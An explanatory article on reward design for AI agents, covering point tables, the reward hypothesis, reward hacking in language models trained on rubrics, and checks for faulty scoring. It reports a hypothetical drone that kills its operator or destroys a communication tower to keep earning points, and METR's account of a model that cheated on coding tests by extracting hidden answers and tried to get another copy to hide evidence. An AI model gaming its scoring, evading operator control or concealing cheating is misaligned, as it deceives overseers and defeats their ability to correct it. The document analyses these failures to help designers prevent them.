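Changing the points per step can affect both an agent that seeks the highest total and one that aims only to finish above zero. Suppose one mission takes 2 steps and earns 3 points per step, for a total of 6, and another takes 10 steps and earns 1 point per step, for a total of 10. The first agent chooses the longer mission, while the second would accept either. If the designer deducts one point per step, perhaps to encourage speed, the shorter mission earns 4 points and the longer one earns 0, so the first agent chooses the shorter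 mission and the second would accept only that one. If the deduction is half a point, both missions earn 5 points.

A constant deduction has this effect when the agent's choices determine how long the mission lasts, but not when every option has the same number of steps, as on a patrol that always lasts an hour.

When an agent makes a single choice among gambles, the designer can put zero anywhere on the utility scale. Designers lose that freedom once points add up over missions of different lengths. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) assigns zero to the empty course of action, in which nothing further happens. The designer can then multiply all the points by the same positive number, but can't add a constant to each step without changing the preferences the points represent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues,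 2023) reaches the same result under somewhat different conditions.

Zero is the value of stopping now. Continuing has a higher expected score than stopping if the agent expects to gain points from it, and a lower one if it expects to lose them. A designer who gives +1 for each step treats a step as worth taking even if it achieves nothing.

### When quitting is the best course

An agent that steadily loses points should quit when it can't expect to gain more than it loses by continuing. Suppose a search drone loses one point a minute and earns 100 points for finding a missing person, which it has probability h of doing each minute. Another minute of searching is worth 100h − 1 points on average. If the drone can stop without losing points, it should search while h is above 1% and stop once h falls below that and is not expected to recover. The designer often wants this, since the battery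 and the crew may be more useful elsewhere.

An agent may end its mission in a way that the designer didn't intend. Suppose a robot loses a point for every step. The exit is 30 steps away and worth 10 points, for a total of −20. A stairwell is two steps away, and falling there ends the mission and takes away 5 points, for a total of −7. The robot therefore goes to the stairwell. To make the exit the better choice, the designer has to make the penalty for falling more than 18 points. If the robot can also switch itself off without a penalty, it scores 0 by doing so at the start, and the exit has to be worth more than 30 points before the robot will set out. If the designer instead adds a point for every step, the robot gains by delaying its arrival.

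An agent that aims only to finish above zero keeps going as long as it has any chance of getting there. In the Wumpus world, under the older table's penalty of 10,000 points for death, an agent that seeks the highest expected total leaves the cave with −1 rather than face a 20% chance of a pit. An agent that aims only to finish above zero counts −1 and death equally as failures, so it goes on for the 80% chance of success, and would do so even if the chance of a pit were 99%.

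Once its total is positive, the same agent quits too early. If a drone has +5 points and can end its mission there, it has no reason to look for a second person, because a search that finds nothing could take it below zero. Breaking ties by expected total doesn't help, since stopping is strictly better for an agent with this aim.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is about what points can express, while *Reward is Enough* made a related claim about how intelligence arises.

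Bowling and colleagues worked out what a designer's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible courses of events, including gambles among them, and list five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
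3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a 50% chance of A is better than a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same result in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
4. Continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad result, there is some probability at which a gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: when the same event comes before two courses, it multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor depends only on that event.

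The first four conditions are the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used for single choices. The fifth lets an agent score each step without looking back at earlier ones. With a factor of 1, it means the designer doesn't mind which of two equally likely courses an extra event delays.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if some set of points and discount factors reproduces them. The value of a course is then the points for its first event plus the discounted value of the rest, with zero for the empty course. The points are fixed up to scale, so the designer can double every entry in the table, but any other change alters how some pair of options compares. (Bonuses for progress based on potentials do alter such comparisons, among missions broken off in different places, even when they leave the best plan unchanged.)

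In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude from results like these that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole table produces, and that two tables that produce the same preferences express the same goal.

### Goals that points can't express

Writing a goal as points therefore commits the designer to all five axioms, including completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness because people can't rank some options against each other.

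Limits on risk can break the third axiom, independence. Suppose the rescue service applies its 5% limit on losing the drone to the plan as a whole. It then prefers the field, with a 30% chance of a find, to the gorge, which has a 60% chance of a find but a 10% risk of losing the drone. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the drone searches or stays at base. Independence requires the service to keep the same preference. But flying to the gorge on heads now carries a 5% risk, which is allowed, and a 30% chance of a find, compared with 15% for the field, so the service prefers the gorge. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected totals can also violate continuity.

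Aiming to finish above zero breaks the fifth axiom. At a running total of zero, the agent in the opening example prefers the safe move, but after an event that takes away 30 points, it prefers the risky one. This breaks the axiom because no factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues give a related example in which the designer wants a steady total. The agent first receives 0 or 1 point by chance, then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. If the penalty for variation is large enough, the best choice is whichever value the agent did not receive by chance, so it depends on the past.

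For both of these aims, the remedy is to include the running total in the situation. Abel and Ho mention later research on agents that track such a total, which allows goals such as keeping it within a range.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that step-by-step points can't express even though it involves no risk. An agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the points depend only on the agent's current square and its move, no way of assigning them makes these four behaviours score higher than all the others.

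The smallest example has the same difficulty and is easier to check. An agent faces two situations with the same two possible actions, and it must choose a different action in each. For instance, a drone might inspect two towers and have to use its ordinary camera on one and its heat camera on the other. Say the ordinary and heat cameras earn a and b points at the first tower, and c and d at the second. The two acceptable plans score a + d and b + c, while the two plans that use the same camera twice score a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than the other two.

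The task becomes easy if the drone's situation includes which camera it used at the first tower, because the designer can then award points for using the other camera at the second tower. But each fact the agent has to remember adds to the number of situations, and rewards that depend on the whole history would be much harder to learn from.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random ones in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly all their tests, points could express only some of the tasks, and the share fell as the acceptable plans became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble the ones designers care about, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that uses a full model of the environment to find a suitable table or report that none exists.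 A task may have a suitable table in each of several environments but no single table that works in all of them.

### Harm that gains pay for

A designer can meet every axiom and still get a total that doesn't reflect serious harm. Suppose a drone finds three people in an hour and then crashes. Its total is 300 − 60 − 200 = +40. Another drone finds one person in an hour and returns undamaged, for 100 − 60 = +40. Anyone who sees only the totals can't tell the two missions apart. If the crash also injured a walker and the table has no entry for injuries, the total is still +40.

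How much harm an agent will accept depends on its aim. If it seeks the highest expected total, earlier successes don't make it more willing to risk a crash, because losing the drone subtracts 200 points whatever the running total. If it wants only to finish above zero, the more points it has, the more harm it can do and still succeed. With +250 points and one action left, for example, it is indifferent between landing safely and losing the drone, because it finishes above zero either way.

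The same thing can happen across many missions. If each mission earns 20 points apart from accidents, and a fatal accident deducts 1,000, the fleet's total stays positive as long as fewer than one mission in 50 ends in a death. The total doesn't record that the people who die are not the ones who gain from the other missions. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers the limit to one mission in 500, but enough successful missions can still offset a death.

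Some designers may want to stop an agent from accepting more risk of a very bad outcome in exchange for points. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study preferences in which any chance of such an outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. These preferences break continuity, the assumption that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as one in between. Expressing them takes two numbers, the chance of avoiding the outcome and the ordinary points, with points used only to break ties. In the paper's four-step example, some moves carry a 10% chance of the unsafe outcome. The agent gives up a high reward on one side to reduce that risk, but goes for the higher reward when both sides are equally safe.

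This is a form of strict priority, so it would keep the search drone at base. A service that accepts some risk can still count crashes and injuries separately and set a limit for each. Its records would then show that one of the +40 missions found three people and lost a drone, while the other found one person and lost nothing.

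## How agents raise the score without doing the job

An agent that chooses actions by their points can earn a high score without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. It differs from ordinary failure, where the score is also low, and from doing the job in a way nobody expected.

People also raise scores without doing the job. Goodhart's law, named after an economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a rescue service's records show that flights covering more ground find more people, so it gives its drone 10 points for every square kilometre covered. Flying low, the drone covers one square kilometre an hour and would notice 80% of the people there. Flying high, it covers four and would notice 5%. An hour of flying high earns 40 points instead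 of 10, but if people are equally likely to be anywhere, the drone finds a quarter as many.
Flights that covered more ground found more people in the old records because the pilots were trying to find someone and flew low enough to do so.

Flying too high is one of several ways to raise a score without doing the job:

| Mechanism | What a search drone might do |
|---|---|
| Collecting a repeatable bonus | Report the same hiker again and again, at 20 points a report |
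| Satisfying the measure and not the purpose | Cover ground from too high to see anyone |
| Avoiding a penalty by an unlisted route | Ditch in a lake, because only crashes on land lose points |
| Interfering with the scoring | Add a find to the log that determines its points |

### Collecting the same points again

The best-known example of a repeatable bonus comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the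 wrong way along the track, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in the CoastRunners boat race as a progress bonus that changed the best policy, like the bonus that kept a simulated bicycle riding in circles. The lagoon where the agent circled was worth so much because its three targets kept reappearing. If each target had counted only once, the lagoon would have been worth three hits. A prize for finishing might only have made the agent leave the lagoon at the last moment.

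### Satisfying the rubric

A language model trained against a rubric can raise its score by adding sentences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and scientific questions. During training, another model graded each answer using a rubric written for that question. Afterwards, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

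In the medical run with the more accurate training grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
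| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap to what the rubrics rewarded. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was on avoiding faults, such as false statements. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

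During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met, counted by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given each group's weight in the total score, the gain added about 13.4 points out of 100 and the loss removed about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every criterion about faults, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored well above where it started. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add those to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the case. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and answers contained more claims overall, including more false ones.

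This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also trained each version only once. The judging without a rubric wasn't neutral about length, because the panel was instructed to rate conciseness and to place a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Some of the 78.4% may therefore reflect those instructions, although they don't explain the lower marks for correctness as easily.

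### Exploiting a judge's mistakes

A rubric can also fail because the judge applies it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper grader that agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The better grader agreed on 92% in each field. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of points from newly met criteria that all three panel members would have refused.

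With the cheaper grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's new points came from the grader's errors. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake: they gave full marks when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point.

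Trained with the weaker grader, the model raised its HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, but the score then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even though that grader kept giving it higher marks. With the stronger grader, its score ended at 0.316.

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer by the rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of the two scores, with one added preference at a time, on either medical questions or instruction-following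 tasks.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It didn't learn to use blessings when following instructions or the special layout when answering medical questions, possibly because these features were too rare in those answers for training to reinforce them. The table shows the six successes alongside a model trained without any planted preference. Each task has its own test, so scores are comparable only within a task.

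| Task | Planted preference | Step at which exploitation began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | None | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

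Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medical questions, so two of the medical models still improved slightly, but less than the model with an unbiased judge. Self-praise was the last habit to appear in both tasks and coincided with the lowest scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest that some habits appeared sooner because training for quality did little to discourage them. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the favoured words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers, so training for quality discouraged it until the bonus outweighed that effect.

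Because only the planted preference differed between runs, this experiment gives better evidence of cause than a comparison of answers before and after training. However, the planted biases, such as adding half a point for a blessing, were unusually simple compared with a real judge's, and the results come mainly from one small model. A general test may also miss the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to a wide range of questions, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted preference scored 8.5.

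### Avoiding the penalty and keeping the points

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites and a human operator had the final say on each strike. By his account, when the operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it that it would lose points for this, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

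None of this happened, even in a simulation. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Air Force Times, 2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson denied on 2 June that the service had run any such simulation and called the story a thought experiment. Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, that he had misspoken. He added that the outcome was plausible even without a test: "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to."

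We can check the story's reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose ten sites are worth 10 points each, the operator forbids four of the strikes, and the drone may strike whenever it receives no order to stop.

| Penalties in the point table | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Switch off its own receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −200 for killing the operator | 60 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
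| −200 each for the operator and the tower | 60 | −100 | −100 | 100 |

Each penalty deters only the act it names. In the second row the operator survives, which is an improvement, but the drone still gains 40 points by not hearing the order, so it switches to whichever remaining way of missing the order loses the fewest points. A designer who adds penalties one by one has to anticipate every such method before the drone uses it.

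The result also depends on the assumption about silence. If the drone earned points only for strikes that the operator had approved, it would earn nothing by killing the operator and 60 by obeying. But it would then have an incentive to obtain approvals it shouldn't have, perhaps by sending the operator a misleading picture of a forbidden site. In *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* (2023), the defence news site The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human permission to fire could have fired without it, and why the designers would merely deduct points for attacks on their own side instead of making them impossible. But a rule that prevented attacks only on the operator would leave the tower as exposed as it is in the second row.

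A hypothetical like Hamilton's can show that a point table ranks a harmful plan first. Hamilton was right that nobody needs an experiment to see this incentive, since it only takes adding up the points. But a hypothetical can't show that an agent would ever find the plan. During training, a drone would have to attack the operator at least once by chance, or predict the effect of doing so, and many simulations don't contain an operator or a tower to attack. The plausibility of the outcome also depends on how often such behaviour occurs and how well the safeguards around a real weapon work, which a hypothetical can't show either.

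### Getting at the tests

Agents now do some of this in practice. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the programming ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

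METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

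| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

No way of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the five cheating attempts are excluded. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly, and the 80% figure is too high if it couldn't have solved them all. The 60% figure may also be too high, since a model has most to gain from cheating on the tasks it finds hardest. When METR excluded cheating attempts, it also lost all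 its data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate may differ in other tests. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

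Unlike the search drone, GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't add up points as it works. It probably learned to value passing tests from rewards in training, but METR measured the model's behaviour, not its cause. In its June 2026 progress report, METR wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them. It knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. In August, METR (2026) reported that agents in a security test had seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers.

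METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since a developer that catches this much misbehavior would probably catch worse. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. If a later model appears to cheat less, it may have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it.

### Whether the point table is to blame

A defender of scoring can reply that these faults belong to particular point tables, because the lagoon's targets had unlimited value and the rubrics put almost no weight on errors. Better tables do seem to help. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared judging with and without the rubric on HealthBench, whose criteria put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. The two methods favoured the same model on 58.5% of prompts where neither produced a tie, compared with 27.8% for the original rubrics. HealthBench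 also uses different questions, so the balance of the criteria may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

The reply is less useful as advice to a designer, who has to find the fault before the agent does. An agent that follows fixed rules doesn't look for ways around them, even if the rules are bad. A scoring agent compares every action it can think of, so it also finds the gaps in its points table. A table can therefore work well for years with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one.

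There is also a mathematical limit on how far a point table can differ from its purpose and remain safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) defines a pair of tables as hackable if some change of plan raises the expected total on one and lowers it on the other. When an agent can follow any plan, including plans that choose actions at random, any two tables that rank the plans differently are hackable, unless one of them gives every plan the same total.

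Suppose a drone carries medicine to a village. A full load is worth 10 to the villagers and half a load is worth 9, because half is enough to last until morning. The point table awards points by weight, so a full load earns 10, half a load earns 5 and no delivery earns 0. This ranks the three results correctly. But suppose the drone can either deliver half a load for certain or try for a full load with a 30% chance of crashing on the way. The risky flight has an expected score of 7 and the safe one scores 5, so the drone takes the risk, even though the safe flight is worth 9 to the villagers and the risky one is worth only 7 on average. To prevent this, designers have to get the differences in value between results right as well as their order, and few know those differences exactly.

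The theorem doesn't establish how much damage a gap will do or whether a given agent will find it. If the drone could always be sure of delivering a full load, it would do so under either set of values, so the wrong number for half a load wouldn't matter. The same work proves that if an agent can choose only from a finite list of plans, there is always a safe table that differs from the true one and doesn't score every plan equally. A designer can therefore make an imperfect table safer by limiting what the agent can do.

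Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, attribute exploitation partly to training against any single fixed rubric. They compare it to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of the general pattern. Many different checklists could represent what makes a medical answer good, and a model that trains on one of them for long enough will also learn its wording and omissions. That fits the run with the cheaper grader, where the answers improved for 200 steps before they got worse.

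The reply fits interference with the scoring least well, because changing the entries in the table doesn't remove it. If an agent learns from the points in a log and can write to the log, it can record a thousand finds whether each is worth 1 point or 100. The search drone is safer in this respect because it applies the table to its own forecasts of what will happen, and a false log entry scores zero because it doesn't find anybody. An agent trained on recorded scores lacks this protection, since training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high score, including writing the false entry.

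## Testing and correcting a scoring system

A designer can find many faults in a point table before any agent uses it. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for such faults and tried them on published work about self-driving cars. A table that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while one that fails any of the last four may have one and needs a closer look. The drone's table gives +100 for a find, −1 per minute and −200 for losing the drone.

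| Check | Question | Answer for the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewarded methods | Do any points go to a way of working instead of a result? | No |
| 2. Preference order | Do the totals rank whole missions as people would? | Doubtful |
| 3. Indifference point | Would people accept the risks that the table accepts? | Only if one lost drone is a fair price for two finds |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the agent earn points by doing something unwanted? | It could, if two reports of one person count as two finds |
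| 5. Missing results | Does anything that matters have no entry? | Yes: frightened horses and injuries on the ground |
| 6. Double counting | Do two entries measure the same result? | No, unless someone adds a charge for battery use |
| 7. Trial and error | Did anyone change the points to help the agent learn? | Depends where the −200 came from |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the written task cover the points, discounting, step length and how a mission ends? | No: it doesn't say when a mission ends |

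Bonuses for progress can pass the first check if they come from a technique known to leave the best plan unchanged, such as potentials. Knox and colleagues studied in detail ten of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, including eight of the 13 that rewarded methods. None of the eight separated its bonuses from the points for results. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other research teams for the missing details.

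### Ranking whole missions

People find it hard to score a drive consistently, but they can often say at once which of two drives is better. For the second check, a designer writes down two courses of events, asks people which they prefer and adds up the points for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could work out totals for nine of the ten tables, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. (One of the seven was for a racing game.)

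The scoring table published with CARLA, a driving simulator, can give a crash a higher score than staying parked. According to Knox and colleagues, the car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 points for swerving fully out of its lane and at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h scores about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0.

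The drone's table has a similar problem. If the drone finds the person after 15 minutes and then crashes, it scores 100 − 15 − 200 = −115. If it returns after 15 minutes without finding anyone, it scores −15. Most rescue services would presumably prefer the first outcome, which requires a penalty below 100 for losing the drone. But a service that accepts a 10% chance of losing the drone only when the chance of finding the person is at least 90% needs a penalty of 900. The same people could easily give both answers, and no single penalty fits both. The designer then has to ask what else those people were considering, such as the danger to anyone below the drone.

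With many pairs of missions, the designer can measure how often the table ranks them the same way people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind and warns that it will mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want. High agreement can also hide a serious mistake. Five missions make ten pairs, and if the table ranks nine correctly, the one it gets wrong may be the pair that includes the fatal accident.

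### Calculating an indifference point

An indifference point shows how much risk a table accepts. Take a bad result A, a safe result B and a good result C. The table rates B as equal to a gamble between C and A when the chance of C is

p = (B − A) / (C − A)

One of the two driving tables that ranked the parked car above the crash was for crossing a junction. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1 and waiting until time runs out −1. The indifference point, where trying to cross and waiting have the same average score, is therefore a success rate of (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, so a car that crashes less than about once every 110 metres scores higher on average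 than one that doesn't move.

The other table allows about one crash per kilometre. It was the strictest of the nine, yet it still allows 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They had to assume speeds and route lengths for many of these calculations, but different assumptions are unlikely to close such a wide gap.

A designer might set a low penalty on purpose, because an agent that still drives badly could learn never to move if the penalty is high. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

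If we ignore time, the search drone's indifference point is 200/300, or two finds for each lost drone. If each flight takes 15 minutes and we count that time, it rises to 215/300, or about two and a half finds for each lost drone.

The operators may not agree with that trade-off. They can check it by converting both outcomes to money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for preventing a death. If one find in ten saves a life, a find is worth $1.16 million, and the −200 is right only if losing the drone does $2.3 million of harm. If the only harm is the loss of a $58,000 drone, the penalty should be 5 points. The −200 could still be reasonable if the crash might hurt someone, or if the service has no other drone for the next search.

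### Sweeping the weights

After these questions, the operators may still be unsure of a number. A weight sweep recalculates the agent's choice over the whole range of values that they consider reasonable. With F points for a find, L for a lost drone and m for each minute, the gorge beats the field by

0.3F − 0.1L − 5m

At present this comes to 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 points. Changing one number at a time gives the values at which the drone switches:

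| Quantity | Present value | The field wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a find | 100 | below 83 |
| Points lost with the drone | 200 | above 250 |
| Points lost per minute | 1 | above 2 |
| Chance of a find in the gorge | 60% | below 55% |
| Chance of losing the drone in the gorge | 10% | above 12.5% |

Small changes can also add up. With 90 points for a find and 225 for a loss, the field wins by half a point, although neither change alone would be enough. Lowering each of the three point values by 25%, leaving it unchanged or raising it by 25% gives 27 possible tables. The gorge wins in 19, the field wins in seven and they tie in one.

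A sweep should also record how many expected points a wrong choice would lose. Choosing the gorge over the field loses one expected point if the true penalty is 260, and 65 if it is 900.

The drone plans from forecasts, so it can recalculate its choice instantly. An agent that learns from experience must retrain for every points table in the sweep, and the results then depend on how it learns as well as on the points.

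### Tuning points by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest point table by trial and error. Points designed this way can end up suiting one learning method instead of the task.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The point table has four entries, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried nine values for each entry, discarded the obviously wrong tables, and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 tables under every setting.

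They then ranked the tables by the agents' true scores during training. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Agents trained with one table stayed fed for about 94,000 steps of training at a discount factor of 0.8 and for about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 tables, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. Because these scores cover all of training, they partly reflect how quickly an agent learned and not only what it would do in the end.

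The researchers also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the same task. Each person chose the points, the algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of the final tables of points (53%) were wrong for at least one layout of the grid, so an agent following them perfectly would have eaten less than it could. 25 of the tables worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

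Most of these mistakes came from rating each situation separately. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and +1 for being neither. The order looks reasonable, but the best plan under these points is to stay at the water and drink forever. This earns 0.3 points a step, whereas an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and lose a point a step until it gets back to the water. Although 83% of participants rated situations this way, only 30% mentioned that the points would add up over time.

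Booth and colleagues also found signs that people fitted their points to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several tables and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier abandoned a table that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This bar was fairly low, since a table needed only four more fed steps per round of 200 with one algorithm. But some differences were large. For example, one participant gave up a table that kept an agent fed for 28 steps a round and submitted one that kept it fed for only 0.2 with the same algorithm.

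This was a single toy task with a known true score, which most real tasks lack. Still, the mistakes would probably be harder to notice in a larger task. Suppose a drone keeps crashing in training, and its designer lowers the penalty from 200 to 50 to make it explore more. If nobody restores the old value, the finished drone will choose the gorge over the field whenever the risk of loss is below 50%. Knox and colleagues accept adjustments to a separate progress bonus. They also accept changes to the main table when the designer has learned something about the task's real aims by watching the agent.

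### Searching for loopholes with a separate measure

Knox and colleagues suggest checking for loopholes by taking a sequence of events in which the agent did something unwanted, changing as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the totals. If the drone scores 180 when it reports the same hiker twice in 20 minutes but 80 when it reports the hiker once, the table awards points for the repeat. The designer of a planning agent can look for such cases before any flight by having the planner list its highest-scoring missions and reading them.

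This works only if someone recognizes the behaviour as unwanted, so the designer also needs a measure of success that the agent never trains on. For the drone, the service could count the different people its crews reached. A widening gap between this count and the drone's points would suggest a loophole, even if nobody knew what it was.

Measuring results separately from the score matters more now that language models can tune scoring systems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a scoring program, trains a simulated robot with it, studies the results and revises the program. The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback.

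Two of the researchers then watched videos of the robots. Nine of 67 humanoid robots trained to walk or crawl earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own points, and the researchers judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Simple hand-written programs scored about as well by making the robot hop along facing backwards or rock on the spot. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch earned a high score even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate score for the patient's preferences.

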